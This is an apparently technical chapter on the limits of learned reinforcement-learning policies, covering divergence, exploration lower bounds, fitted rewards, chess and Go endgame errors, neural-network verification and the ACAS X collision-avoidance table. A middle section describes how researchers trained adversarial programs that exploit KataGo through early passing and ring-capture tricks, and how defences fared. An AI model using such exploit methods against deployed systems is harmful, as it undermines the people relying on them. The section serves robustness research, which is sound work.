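Sutton and Barto call the combination behind this failure the "deadly triad". Its parts are function approximation, bootstrapping (computing targets from the learner's own estimates), and off-policy training (updating states in different proportions from those in which the policy being learned would visit them). In this example, removing any one of them is enough:

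| Change | Effect on w |
|---|---|
| None | × 1.08 per update |
| Separate entries in a table | No shared weight, so no growth |
| Actual return of 0 as the target | × 0.9 per update |
| One update of each state per run | × 0.648 per run |

The last figure is 1.08 × 0.6, because updating the second state multiplies w by 0.6. The weight grows again only if the learner updates the first state at least seven times for each update of the second. Divergence here requires the learner to use a state's value in its targets but rarely visit that state to correct the value.

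Q-learning with a neural network contains all three parts of the triad, yet DQN learned to play dozens of Atari games. A target network, which is a copy of the weights that supplies the targets and stays frozen between updates, helped stabilise it. Target networks often help in practice, but the two-state learner would still diverge with one. While the copy is frozen, w settles at 1.8 times the copied weight, so w grows by a factor of 1.8 each time the copy is updated.

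### Good features, expensive exploration

Divergence is a fault of the update rule, and another algorithm may avoid it. But even the best algorithm may be unable to explore cheaply. Suppose someone supplies d features, numbers φ₁(s, a) to φ_d(s, a) that describe each state-action pair, and guarantees that the optimal values are a weighted sum of them:

Q∗(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a)

Only the d weights are unknown. If the learner could observe the optimal values of d suitable state-action pairs, it could solve d equations for the weights and then compute the best action in every state. However, an optimal value is the return from acting optimally for the rest of the run, which the learner has not yet learned to do.

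Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, prove that no method can overcome this in general. Their learner has a simulator and knows the features. For runs of H steps, there are still problems where the number of samples it needs is at least

min( e^Ω(d), Ω(2^H) )

The symbol Ω means "at least of this order" and leaves out constant factors. If those factors were 1, a problem with 100 features and 50 steps would take 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) samples to find 100 numbers.

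The hard problems have many actions, only one of which is good. A d-dimensional space can have exponentially many nearly perpendicular vectors, and the construction has one action for each. The unknown weights θ equal the good action's vector. Trying any other action gives almost no information about θ, because that action's vector is nearly perpendicular to θ. The good action's advantage also shrinks at each step. By the end of the run, where the reward is random, the advantage is exponentially small and hard to detect through the noise. The learner therefore has to try exponentially many actions or sample the final reward exponentially many times.

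Some further assumption is therefore necessary, and Weisz and colleagues review several that work. One is an absence of randomness. For fully deterministic problems there is a method that takes at most d suboptimal actions over any number of runs. Another is the linear MDP, for which Chi Jin and colleagues obtained positive results in 2020. In a linear MDP the expected rewards and the transition probabilities are themselves weighted sums of the features:

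r(s, a) = Σᵢ φᵢ(s, a) ρᵢ  and  p(s′ | s, a) = Σᵢ φᵢ(s, a) μᵢ(s′)

Let V be any estimate of the state values, however poor. Putting both sums into the Bellman equation gives the target

Σᵢ φᵢ(s, a) [ ρᵢ + γ Σₛ′ μᵢ(s′) V(s′) ]

which is again a weighted sum of the features. The function can thus represent every target on the way to the solution, while the weaker assumption guarantees only that it can represent the solution itself. The learner then needs data that cover the d directions of the feature space, which may take very few states, and the cost grows polynomially instead of exponentially.

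The two-state example meets the weaker assumption but not the stronger one. Its optimal values equal its single feature multiplied by w = 0. The stronger assumption would require every transition probability from the second state to be twice the corresponding probability from the first, which is impossible because the probabilities from each state must add up to 1. Any finite problem becomes a linear MDP if each state-action pair has its own feature, but d is then the number of pairs and the function is a table.

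Real features never represent values exactly. Suppose d features represent the values of every policy to within an error ε. Weisz and colleagues report that a polynomial number of samples is then enough to find a policy within about √d · ε of optimal, but that finding one within about ε can again take exponentially many. With 100 features, the guarantee for a polynomial number of samples is therefore about ten times looser than the approximation error. A neural network's features are learned during training, so an engineer usually can't establish that any of these assumptions hold for it.

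### Exploration bonuses

Optimistic tabular algorithms, such as R-MAX and UCB1, depend on visit counts. In a large state space the learner almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so nearly all the counts are 0 or 1 and can't guide exploration. Practitioners therefore estimate how familiar a state looks instead of counting visits, and add a bonus to the reward for unfamiliar states.

Marc Bellemare and colleagues proposed one such estimate, the pseudo-count, in 2016. The learner fits a model that assigns a probability to each state it might observe. Let P be the probability of a state before the model trains on it once more, and P′ the probability afterwards. With true counts, a state seen N times in n observations would have P = N/n and P′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving these for N gives

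N = P (1 − P′) / (P′ − P)

If the probability rises from 0.010 to 0.011, the pseudo-count is 9.9, and the learner treats the state as one it has visited about ten times. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, a DQN learner with this bonus reached 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level, while one without it reached 2.

Random network distillation, which Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, computes an exploration bonus without a probability model. It trains one network to predict the output of another, whose weights are random and fixed, in the states the learner visits. The prediction error is the bonus, which is large in unfamiliar states and shrinks as the learner revisits them.

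Both methods widen coverage, but neither can confirm that it is complete, because the familiarity estimate is a fitted function. A state the learner has never seen may have a pseudo-count of ten if it resembles states the learner has seen. A corridor with a thin wire across it looks much like an empty one, so the bonus for exploring it may be close to zero. In a table, by contrast, a count of zero always means that the learner has never tried that state-action pair.

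### Rewards from a fitted function

Rewards can come from a fitted function too. When nobody can write down suitable rewards, people may rate examples of behaviour, and a program fits a reward function to their ratings. An engineer can read all eight rewards in the robot's model, but a fitted function has no such list, and its output in any situation that nobody rated is inferred from the ratings.

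Suppose people rate a delivery robot 1 when it moves at 1 metre per second and 2 when it moves at 2 metres per second, the fastest they have seen it go. A straight line fitted to these ratings gives a reward of 8 at 8 metres per second, a speed at which the robot would injure someone. A learner that maximises this reward goes as fast as it can.

Maximisation also selects for errors where there is no such trend. If 1,000 options are equally good and the reward function has independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the option with the highest output is overrated by about 3.2 on average. A complete reward table can also contain mistakes, but an engineer can find a wrong entry by reading the table.

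### Leela and the endgame tablebases

Chess endings allow a direct count of how often a network's inference fails, because a tablebase holds the correct result of every position. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, ran Leela Chess Zero on every non-trivial position with three or four pieces in which the choice of move affects the result. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They compared a strong network with a weak one from early in the same training run. Each chose moves with and without Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations before each move. In the six four-piece endings, which contain 20.6 million positions, the totals are:

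| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,061,880 (10.0%) | 171,936 (0.83%) |
| Strong | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.0035%) |

Training and search each removed most of the mistakes, and together they left mistakes in about one in 29,000 positions. With three pieces, the strong network made five mistakes without search and none with it. This is impressive evidence that the program generalised, since no one gave it the tablebase. But the policy, though very good, is still not complete, because an exact table for these endings contains no mistakes.

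When Haque and colleagues grouped positions by the number of moves needed to settle the result, the network without search erred more often in groups with fewer positions. In the queen against rook ending, where only 3.4% of positions are draws, the strong network's error rate was 2.0% for draws and 0.15% for wins. This would be expected if the network had seen the rarer kinds of position less often in training, but Haque and colleagues left counting the positions in the training games to future work.

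More pieces make the problem harder. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero*, compared the networks of two leading programs on a 1% sample of six five-piece endings. With a bishop and knight against a pawn, Leela's network made a mistake in 3.4% of the won positions and 3.6% of the drawn ones, while Stockfish's made a mistake in 4.3% and 7.5%. Search considerably reduced both programs' mistakes in the four-piece endings where the researchers tried it. Haque (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection*, a thesis that preceded the published study, also covers five-piece endings. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, report from this line of work that some five-piece endings are far too hard for even the strongest available network with deep search.

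Search is meant to correct the network's inference, but even a deep search can leave states unexplored because the network guides it. In *Chess AI* (2021), Leela examined 60 million positions in a puzzle without finding the forced checkmate. Of those positions, 92.5% followed one wrong move and 7.4% followed the check that starts the mate. The network had given the wrong move a prior probability of 15.8% and the check 7.4%, which partly explains the imbalance.

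Husna and Müller similarly compared KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, with an exact solver for endgame puzzles whose contested areas are separate. On 22 difficult puzzles, KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 58% without search and in 74% when it examined 100 positions per move. With further search, performance improved and then declined, and some puzzles remained unsolved after more than 200,000 positions. In matches that began from easier winning positions, KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of one set and in all of another.

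### An opponent trained to find mistakes

These comparisons weight every position equally, or sample positions without considering whether an opponent could steer the game there. Wang and colleagues instead trained an opposing program to find positions that KataGo handles badly. KataGo had learned mainly by playing against itself, for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one high-end graphics processor. The opposing program learned by playing against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones. It could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it couldn't see the network's weights and could make only legal moves.

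The first attacker beat a version of KataGo that played without search in 99.9% of games, by getting it to pass too early. Training the attacker took only 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from such passes and trained a new attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it.

Researchers measure KataGo's search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines per move. The second attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a level at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

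The attacker is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. It wins because KataGo misjudges the ring. In the games KataGo lost, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

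Amateurs and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited these weaknesses before. Ordinary games reach only some positions, so a high win rate in them is weak evidence of how well KataGo plays in the rest of the state space.

### Attempts at defence

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. This soon made KataGo nearly immune to the original attacker. But the attacker started winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new version.

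Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences, each against newly trained attackers. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, as it stood in December 2023 and May 2024. For the second, they alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds, with 18% of the defender's training games played against the latest attacker. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, adds a result at a higher visit count. The win rates depend heavily on how much the defender searches:

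| Defender | Attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original, trained further | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
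| After nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Original, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

Each of the three defences failed against at least one new attacker at a high level of search, but they did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, whereas the original attacker won 97% against undefended KataGo. The defender also lost only a few per cent of its games against attacks it had already met. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. In their nine rounds, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist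 them.

Most of the new attacks still used a ring, with small changes in its size, its position or the stones inside it. To a human player these are the same trick and about equally easy to counter. The defended networks had learned the examples they met without learning the general rule. Since the transformer failed as well, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may settle on a way of judging groups that works in its own games, and then rarely explore positions where that judgement fails.

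Later architectures have reduced the weakness. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers and cut the attacker's success rate from 70% to 24%. Their test used 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, so it measures resistance to a known attack. KataGo's first defence had also achieved such resistance. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists adversarial policies among the imperfections of such programs.

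The gap between ordinary strength and resistance to attack also appears outside Go. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), agents for the card game Legends of Code and Magic that were closely matched in direct play differed by 28 points against a learner trained to exploit them. Each result comes from a single training run of that learner, and a run gives only a lower bound on how badly an agent can lose. A longer or luckier run might expose a larger weakness, even if the first run exposed none.

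## What can be proved about a neural-network policy?

A proof covers every case within its assumptions, which a failed attack does not. Whether an engineer can prove a property of a neural network depends first on the number of states, as it does for a table.

### Querying the network in every state

If the environment has a finite model with few enough states, the engineer can turn the network into a table by running it once in each state and recording the action it chooses. She can then treat the table like any stored policy. The network's size affects only how long each run takes.

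Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, present a tool that automates these steps using the model checker Storm. The tool builds the Markov chain by the forward search described earlier, asking the network for an action in each state it reaches. In one of their tests, an agent on a square grid has to avoid two obstacles, and Storm computes the expected time until a collision:

| Grid | States in the chain | Transitions | Time to build | Time to check |
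|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 1,000,000 | 29 million | 52 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 11 × 11 | 1,771,561 | 52 million | 65 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 12 × 12 | 2,985,984 | 89 million | 110 minutes | failed |

The numbers of states are 10⁶, 11⁶ and 12⁶, as expected for three positions with two coordinates each. On the smallest grid, the full MDP has 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 GB. Fixing the policy removed three quarters of the transitions, which made the problem small enough for Storm to handle. With two more rows and columns, it was again too large, because the number of states had tripled.

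A large network can be checked if the model is small. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) checked a network with four layers of 512 neurons, or roughly 800,000 weights, on a model with only 717 states. The model is a benchmark derived from about 17,000 records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. Each clinical state represents a cluster of similar patients and has 47 measurements, and the 25 actions are combinations of two treatments at five dose levels. Storm computed a survival probability of 0.8751 for the best possible policy and 0.633 for the worst. The network's policy reached 0.8751, the highest possible in this model.

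Gross then examined which inputs the network relies on. In 93.4% of the states, the most important input was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. He suspects that the network has learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, and that it may fail outside the model. The exhaustive check can't show whether he is right, because it queries the network only at the average measurements of each cluster, and a real patient's measurements lie between those points.

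### One decision over a range of inputs

To cover the points in between, a verifier has to reason about whole sets of inputs. In the simplest case, which concerns a single decision, the engineer specifies a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs, and asks whether any input in X gives an output in Y. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. X contains all the sensor readings that noise could produce in this situation, and Y contains the outputs that make the robot drive forward.

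Suppose the robot at the gate uses a tiny network to choose its speed when a person is standing nearby. The input x is the person's position in metres to the right of the gate's centre, with negative numbers for positions to the left. The network has two neurons,

h₁ = max(0, x)  and  h₂ = max(0, −x)

and the output is y = h₁ + h₂ − 1.5. The robot goes fast if y is positive and slow otherwise. The engineer requires it to go slow whenever the person is within one metre of the centre, so X is the interval from −1 to 1, and every positive y is unsafe.

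These neurons, called ReLUs, are either off and output 0, or on and output their input unchanged. Once a verifier fixes which neurons are on, the network is a linear formula whose largest value is easy to find. If only h₁ is on, y is x − 1.5, which is at most −0.5. If only h₂ is on, y is −x − 1.5, also at most −0.5. Both are off only at x = 0, where y is −1.5, and they can't both be on. The robot therefore always goes slow when the person is within a metre.

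If the engineer extended the requirement to two metres, the search would find a violation, such as x = 1.8 with y = 0.3, and she could confirm it by running the network once. Proving that no violation exists is harder, because the proof must cover every combination of neurons being on or off. Two neurons have four combinations, and 300 have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Solvers can often rule out many combinations at once, but Marzari and colleagues report that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a method guaranteed to be fast on every network would also quickly solve many other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

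### Bound propagation and branch and bound

Bound propagation avoids the combinations by calculating with ranges. For x between −1 and 1, each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so their sum is between 0 and 2 and y is between −1.5 and 0.5. This range is an over-approximation, meaning it contains every output the network can produce but may also contain others. Here it includes positive values, which the network never produces because h₁ and h₂ can't both be 1.

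The engineer can draw one of three conclusions from an over-approximated range:

| Computed range | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Contains no unsafe output | The requirement holds for every input in X |
| Contains safe and unsafe outputs | Inconclusive |
| Contains only unsafe outputs | Every input in X violates the requirement |

Marzari and colleagues define a violation in this setting by the condition in the last row. A policy that doesn't meet that condition may still be unsafe, because the range may contain some unsafe outputs. A proof of safety must show that the range contains no unsafe outputs.

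When the result is inconclusive, the verifier can use branch and bound, which divides the problem into parts and checks each one. If the verifier splits X at 0, h₂ is 0 throughout the right half and h₁ is between 0 and 1, so y is at most −0.5. The left half gives the same bound, which proves the requirement. A verifier can also split on a neuron, with one branch for "on" and one for "off". In the worst case, the number of branches grows exponentially. Halving the range of each of 20 inputs once gives about a million pieces.

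Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. Plain ranges don't capture that both neurons depend on the same x. Modern verifiers keep this connection by enclosing each neuron's output between straight lines. On the interval from −1 to 1, h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x, so h₁ + h₂ is at most 1. The upper bound on y is therefore −0.5, which is exact and needs no split. In larger networks, the gaps between the lines and the neurons' outputs add up over the layers, so these verifiers still have to split.

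### What the verification tools manage

Developers of such tools compare them at a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. The time limits for the problems in each set could total at most six hours.

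One set uses VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Difficulty also depends heavily on the size of the input set, so the number of weights alone is a poor guide to it. If the engineer in the example asked only about positions between 0.2 and 0.4 metres, h₁ would be on and h₂ off throughout, and there would be nothing to split. A tool can therefore prove a property of a huge network over a tiny region around one image, yet fail on a small network when the region is wide.

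Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The organisers usually didn't know the right answer in advance, so a tool that reported a violation had to supply the input that caused it, and the organisers ran the network on that input. Some tools reported outputs that differed from those computed by the software the organisers used. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic has a similar weakness, because the deployed network rounds its numbers. PyRAT, which came third, takes rounding into account.

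Marzari and colleagues compared verifiers on small reinforcement-learning policies for tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. Tools based on bound propagation consistently outperformed exact solvers as the number of properties grew. All these tests concern single decisions.

### Errors that grow with the horizon

A policy can pass every check on individual decisions and still cause a crash, because a series of actions that each look harmless may lead to a state with no safe way out. To rule this out, an engineer has to verify the closed loop, in which each action changes the next state and therefore the network's next input. This requires a model of how the environment responds.

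Suppose a robot drives along a corridor with walls 2 metres to either side of the centre line. Its offset from the line, s, is at most 1 metre at the start. At each step the network steers the robot back by half its offset, so the next offset is s − 0.5s = 0.5s. After ten steps, the robot is within a millimetre of the line.

A verifier that calculates with plain ranges instead combines an offset between −1 and 1 with a correction between −0.5 and 0.5, and gets a next offset between −1.5 and 1.5. After another step the range is ±2.25 metres, which includes the walls, and after ten steps it is ±58 metres. As with the two neurons, the verifier does not account for the fact that both quantities depend on the same input.

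Linear bounds keep this connection, but they still add a small error at every step. Let e be the error added per step and a the factor by which the system itself stretches or shrinks an existing difference. After t steps, the accumulated error is

e + ae + a²e + … + aᵗ⁻¹e = e (aᵗ − 1) / (a − 1)

With e = 1 cm and a = 0.5, as in the corridor, the total never exceeds 2 cm. If the system amplifies differences by 10% per step, the total is 16 cm after ten steps and almost 12 metres after 50. In practice the total often grows faster than in this formula, because the network's bounds become less accurate as the range of states widens. Marzari and colleagues describe a method by Michael Everett and colleagues (2021) that uses linear approximations of this kind, and note that its results become more conservative as the horizon grows. The engineer can split the starting set into smaller pieces, but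 must then repeat the whole calculation for each.

Policies with memory are harder to verify. A recurrent network carries a hidden state from one decision to the next, so its action depends on what it has seen before. A verifier has to cover every hidden state that some real history could produce. These states are hard to identify, so the verifier usually includes others as well and may report violations that could never occur. Marzari and colleagues point out that when several agents act together, the number of joint states and actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

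### Certificates that cover all time

A certificate replaces a long calculation by a condition on a single step. A barrier function B assigns a number to every state. It proves that the system never reaches an unsafe state if

- B(s) ≤ 0 in every initial state,
- B(s) > 0 in every unsafe state, and
- from any state with B(s) ≤ 0, the next state also has B ≤ 0.

In the corridor, B(s) = |s| − 1 meets all three conditions. The robot starts with an offset of at most 1, B is 1 at the walls, and halving an offset of at most 1 leaves it below 1. This proves safety for any number of steps, and no error accumulates.

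A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a target state. The function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else in some region, and falls as the system moves. For the corridor, V(s) = s² works because each step reduces it to a quarter of its previous value, so the robot approaches the centre line.

These certificates resemble the ones for finite models, which assigned one number to each state and needed a single sweep to check. With continuous states, there are infinitely many conditions to check. Engineers can sometimes check them on paper, but for complicated systems they often train a second network as the certificate. That network may meet the conditions at a million sampled states but fail at a state between them, which could let the system reach an unsafe state. The engineer therefore has to verify the policy network, the environment and the certificate network together.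 Marzari and colleagues conclude that such methods shift the burden of verification without removing it.

The check may still be easier, because it covers one step instead of hundreds. Better verifiers also help. In Kaulen and colleagues' report, the α,β-CROWN team describes a new technique that can cut the running time for network Lyapunov functions by more than half. If a proposed certificate fails the check, the policy may still be safe, because another certificate may work.

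### Verifying a decision tree instead

Another option is to replace the network with something simpler. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) trains a network and then uses it to teach a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. The method, VIPER, lets the tree control the system, records what the network would have done in the states the tree reached, and trains a new tree on all the records so far. The tree therefore also learns what to do in states it reaches only through its own mistakes. VIPER gives more weight to states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. For the Atari game Pong, it produced a tree with 769 nodes that played perfectly, while an older method without this weighting needed 7,967 nodes.

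Bastani and colleagues couldn't prove that this tree always wins, because they had no model of the Atari game. They built a simpler version in which a ball bounces around a box and the player must keep it from hitting the floor. A tree with 31 nodes achieved the maximum score in tests. To prove that it never loses, they only needed to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the box always returns there within 40 steps, since the same argument applies after each return. But the solver Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it.

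Adding one question at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer fixed the flaw. With either change, Z3 proved that the player never loses, and each check took less than five seconds. A network with this flaw could also have a perfect test score.

The other experiments had narrower results. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, a tree with three nodes was enough, and Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up for the first ten steps under a linear approximation of the physics. Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove that a similar tree brings the system to rest, but neither the tree nor the network it came from did so, even though the tree had a perfect score. They had to train another tree from a conventional controller, which they proved stable in a small region around the target, again for an approximation of the physics.

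They also measured how far the state can change before the policy for Atari Pong picks a different action. This took under 2.9 seconds per state for the tree, tested on five states. For a network, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of those states and didn't finish the fifth within an hour. Network verifiers have improved greatly since that comparison was made in 2018.

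These proofs apply only to the tree, so an engineer who deploys the network because it performs slightly better has no proof for it. The two policies may choose the same action in almost every state and still differ in a state that decides the game. To transfer the proof, she would have to show that they agree in every state that matters, which is itself a network verification problem. Counterexamples don't transfer either. In the simplified game, the network didn't make the tree's mistake, but Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether it made others.

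Deploying the tree also has drawbacks. In a simulated running task, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, while the network scored 4,189. The tree for Atari Pong takes the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as input instead of the screen image, and the proof does not cover the program that extracts these numbers.

### Deciding whether a failure was avoidable

When a policy fails a test, the engineer has to find the decision that needs repair. This may not be the last action before a crash, because by then every alternative might also have risked a crash. In a framework that Chaahat Jain and colleagues introduced in 2025, a state is safe if some policy can avoid failure from there whatever happens by chance. A fault is an action by the tested policy that may lead from a safe state to an unsafe one.

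This definition does not depend on how likely an outcome is. At the robot's gate, both "fast" and "slow" can end in a crash, so Gate is unsafe, and so is Start, which leads to it. No policy can have a fault in either state. If the robot could also wait at the gate forever, Gate would be safe, and going through at either speed would be a fault. The framework therefore suits problems where perfect safety is possible.

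Jain and colleagues decide whether a state is safe with TarjanSafe, an algorithm that follows one possible course of action to its end before trying another. It is fast when the actions it tries first lead to a safe policy. But *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) proves that TarjanSafe's running time can grow exponentially with the number of states. The paper's example consists of layers of two states each, where every action may lead to either state in the next layer. With 30 layers, there are 62 states but 2³⁰ (about a billion) paths, and TarjanSafe has to follow all of them.

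They propose a replacement, iPI, based on policy iteration. The algorithm starts with a preferred action in each state and follows the resulting policy. If every action in a state can lead to a state already known to be unsafe, it marks that state as unsafe too. It then switches to other actions where necessary and tries again, until the policy is safe or the starting state is marked. Each unsuccessful pass marks at least one new state. With n states, m actions in total over all states and at most b outcomes per action, the running time is therefore at most of order

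b · m · n

For the 62-state example, this is 2 × 62 × 62, or fewer than 8,000 steps, ignoring constants.

A third algorithm, which works backwards from the failure states, has a better worst case of order b · m, but it ran out of memory in practice because there were too many failure states to list. TarjanSafe and iPI avoid this by looking only at states they reach. The test problems had up to 80 integer variables with values up to 70, and iPI decided almost all cases within a second. TarjanSafe was about as fast on most problems, but iPI scaled exponentially better at confirming safe states in a game modelled on Flappy Bird.

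The bound is polynomial in the number of states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of variables, so these fast results depend on finding an answer after exploring few states. Each result also concerns only one state. The engineer learns which decisions caused the failures her tests found, but gets no proof about runs she didn't test.

### Probabilistic guarantees

If a full proof takes too long, the engineer can instead put an upper limit on how often the network violates a requirement. The simplest way is to draw random inputs from X and run the network on each. If 3,000 inputs produce no violation, then by the rule of three she can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of X is unsafe. The required sample size doesn't depend on the size of the network or how many inputs it has, so the method works for networks far too large for exact verifiers. Other methods, such as the PT-LiRPA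 method described by Marzari and colleagues, combine sampling with linear bounds to calculate an upper limit on the probability of an unsafe action.

A region can cover half the range of each of ten inputs and still fill only 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, of the total volume. All 3,000 samples would miss it with a probability of 5%. The guarantee also depends on how the engineer draws the samples, because in use the robot may spend much of its time in this region, or an opponent may steer it there, as the attackers did with KataGo.

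Some tools map the unsafe region instead of only estimating its size. Mapping it exactly is even harder than finding a single violation. For the pole on a cart, Marzari and colleagues report that PREMAP found 75.5% of the unsafe region in 32 seconds with no error. The probabilistic tool ε-ProVe found 76.5% in two seconds, with an error of 0.27%. Such a map shows the engineer where to collect more training data. But each map misses about a quarter of the unsafe region, so she can't assume that an input outside the mapped region is safe.

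Small risks per decision also add up over a run. If each decision has an independent 0.1% chance of being unsafe, a run of 1,000 decisions has a 63% chance of at least one unsafe decision. The engineer can account for this by sampling complete runs, as with a stored policy, but the result again holds only for the starting states and the environment she sampled.

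## What changed when an aircraft collision table became a neural network?

Most of the policies in the last section controlled games or small benchmark systems. ACAS X, a family of systems that prevent collisions between aircraft, is a harder case. The US Federal Aviation Administration leads its development as the successor to TCAS, whose requirements Chan and colleagues analysed in 1998. Nearly the same decision logic exists as a table and as a set of neural networks, and researchers have tried to verify both.

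Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand over many years. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, report that nobody could justify some of these rules any longer, and that correcting one part of the logic could disturb others. They proposed that engineers model how aircraft and pilots behave and let a computer find the best advice by dynamic programming. They expected difficulty with certification, because engineers might not understand the resulting logic by reading it and would also have to justify the method that produced it.

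Once per second, ACAS X compares the position and motion of its own aircraft with those of another, the "intruder". It then issues either an advisory, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", or "clear of conflict", which places no restriction on the pilot. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, gives only vertical advisories. ACAS Xu, for larger unmanned aircraft, and ACAS sXu, for small ones, can also call for turns. The safety property is that no near mid-air collision occurs, meaning that two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Researchers often call these events collisions.

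### Computing the table

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe how the table of an early version came about. Its states combine the height difference between the aircraft, their two climbing rates, the previous advisory, whether the pilot is following it, and the time until the aircraft meet horizontally, which runs down from 40 seconds. The three continuous quantities have 21 grid values each, and there are 13 combinations of advisory and pilot response, so the number of states is

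21³ × 13 × 40 = 4,815,720

The MDP uses costs instead of rewards. A collision costs most, and the system also pays for each alert, for reversing an advisory and for strengthening one. Dynamic programming starts at time 0, where a state costs nothing unless the aircraft are colliding, and works backwards one second at a time:

Tₜ(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) minₐ′ Tₜ₋₁(s′, a′)

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost of advisory a in state s, and Tₜ(s, a) is the expected total cost when t seconds remain. Because t only decreases, the program computes each Tₜ only once.

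The next state rarely falls on a grid point. If the grid has heights of 100 and 200 feet and the model predicts 130, the program assigns 70% of the probability to 100 feet and 30% to 200. In flight, the system interpolates the stored scores with the same kind of weights and picks the advisory with the best interpolated score. Later versions also adjust the scores during flight, for example when the ground is near. Engineers call these adjustments online costs.

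### How likely is a collision?

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou checked this table with their own probabilistic model checker because PRISM could load a simplified version of the model but not analyse it. From the worst starting state, the probability of a collision was 6.92 × 10⁻⁴. This figure depends heavily on the assumed pilot as well as on the table. In their model, the pilot has only a one in six chance each second of starting to follow a first climb or descend advisory. With a pilot who always reacts immediately, the probability of a collision fell to 2.30 × 10⁻⁸, about 30,000 times lower.

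The check also found that when the aircraft were at nearly the same height and less than about 12 seconds apart, the system could report "clear of conflict" although a collision was likely. This happened because the system was penalized for issuing an alert even when the alert would probably fail. The probability of reaching such a situation was at most 0.3% from any starting state.

The result of the check depended on the grid. With 41 values for each continuous quantity, the average collision probability over a chosen range of starting states was 4.85 × 10⁻⁴. With 101 values for each climbing rate and 201 for the height, it was 2.90 × 10⁻⁴ for the same policy. Nearly 39 million simulations without a grid gave about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. Coarser grids overestimated the risk here, but they are not guaranteed to do so in other cases.

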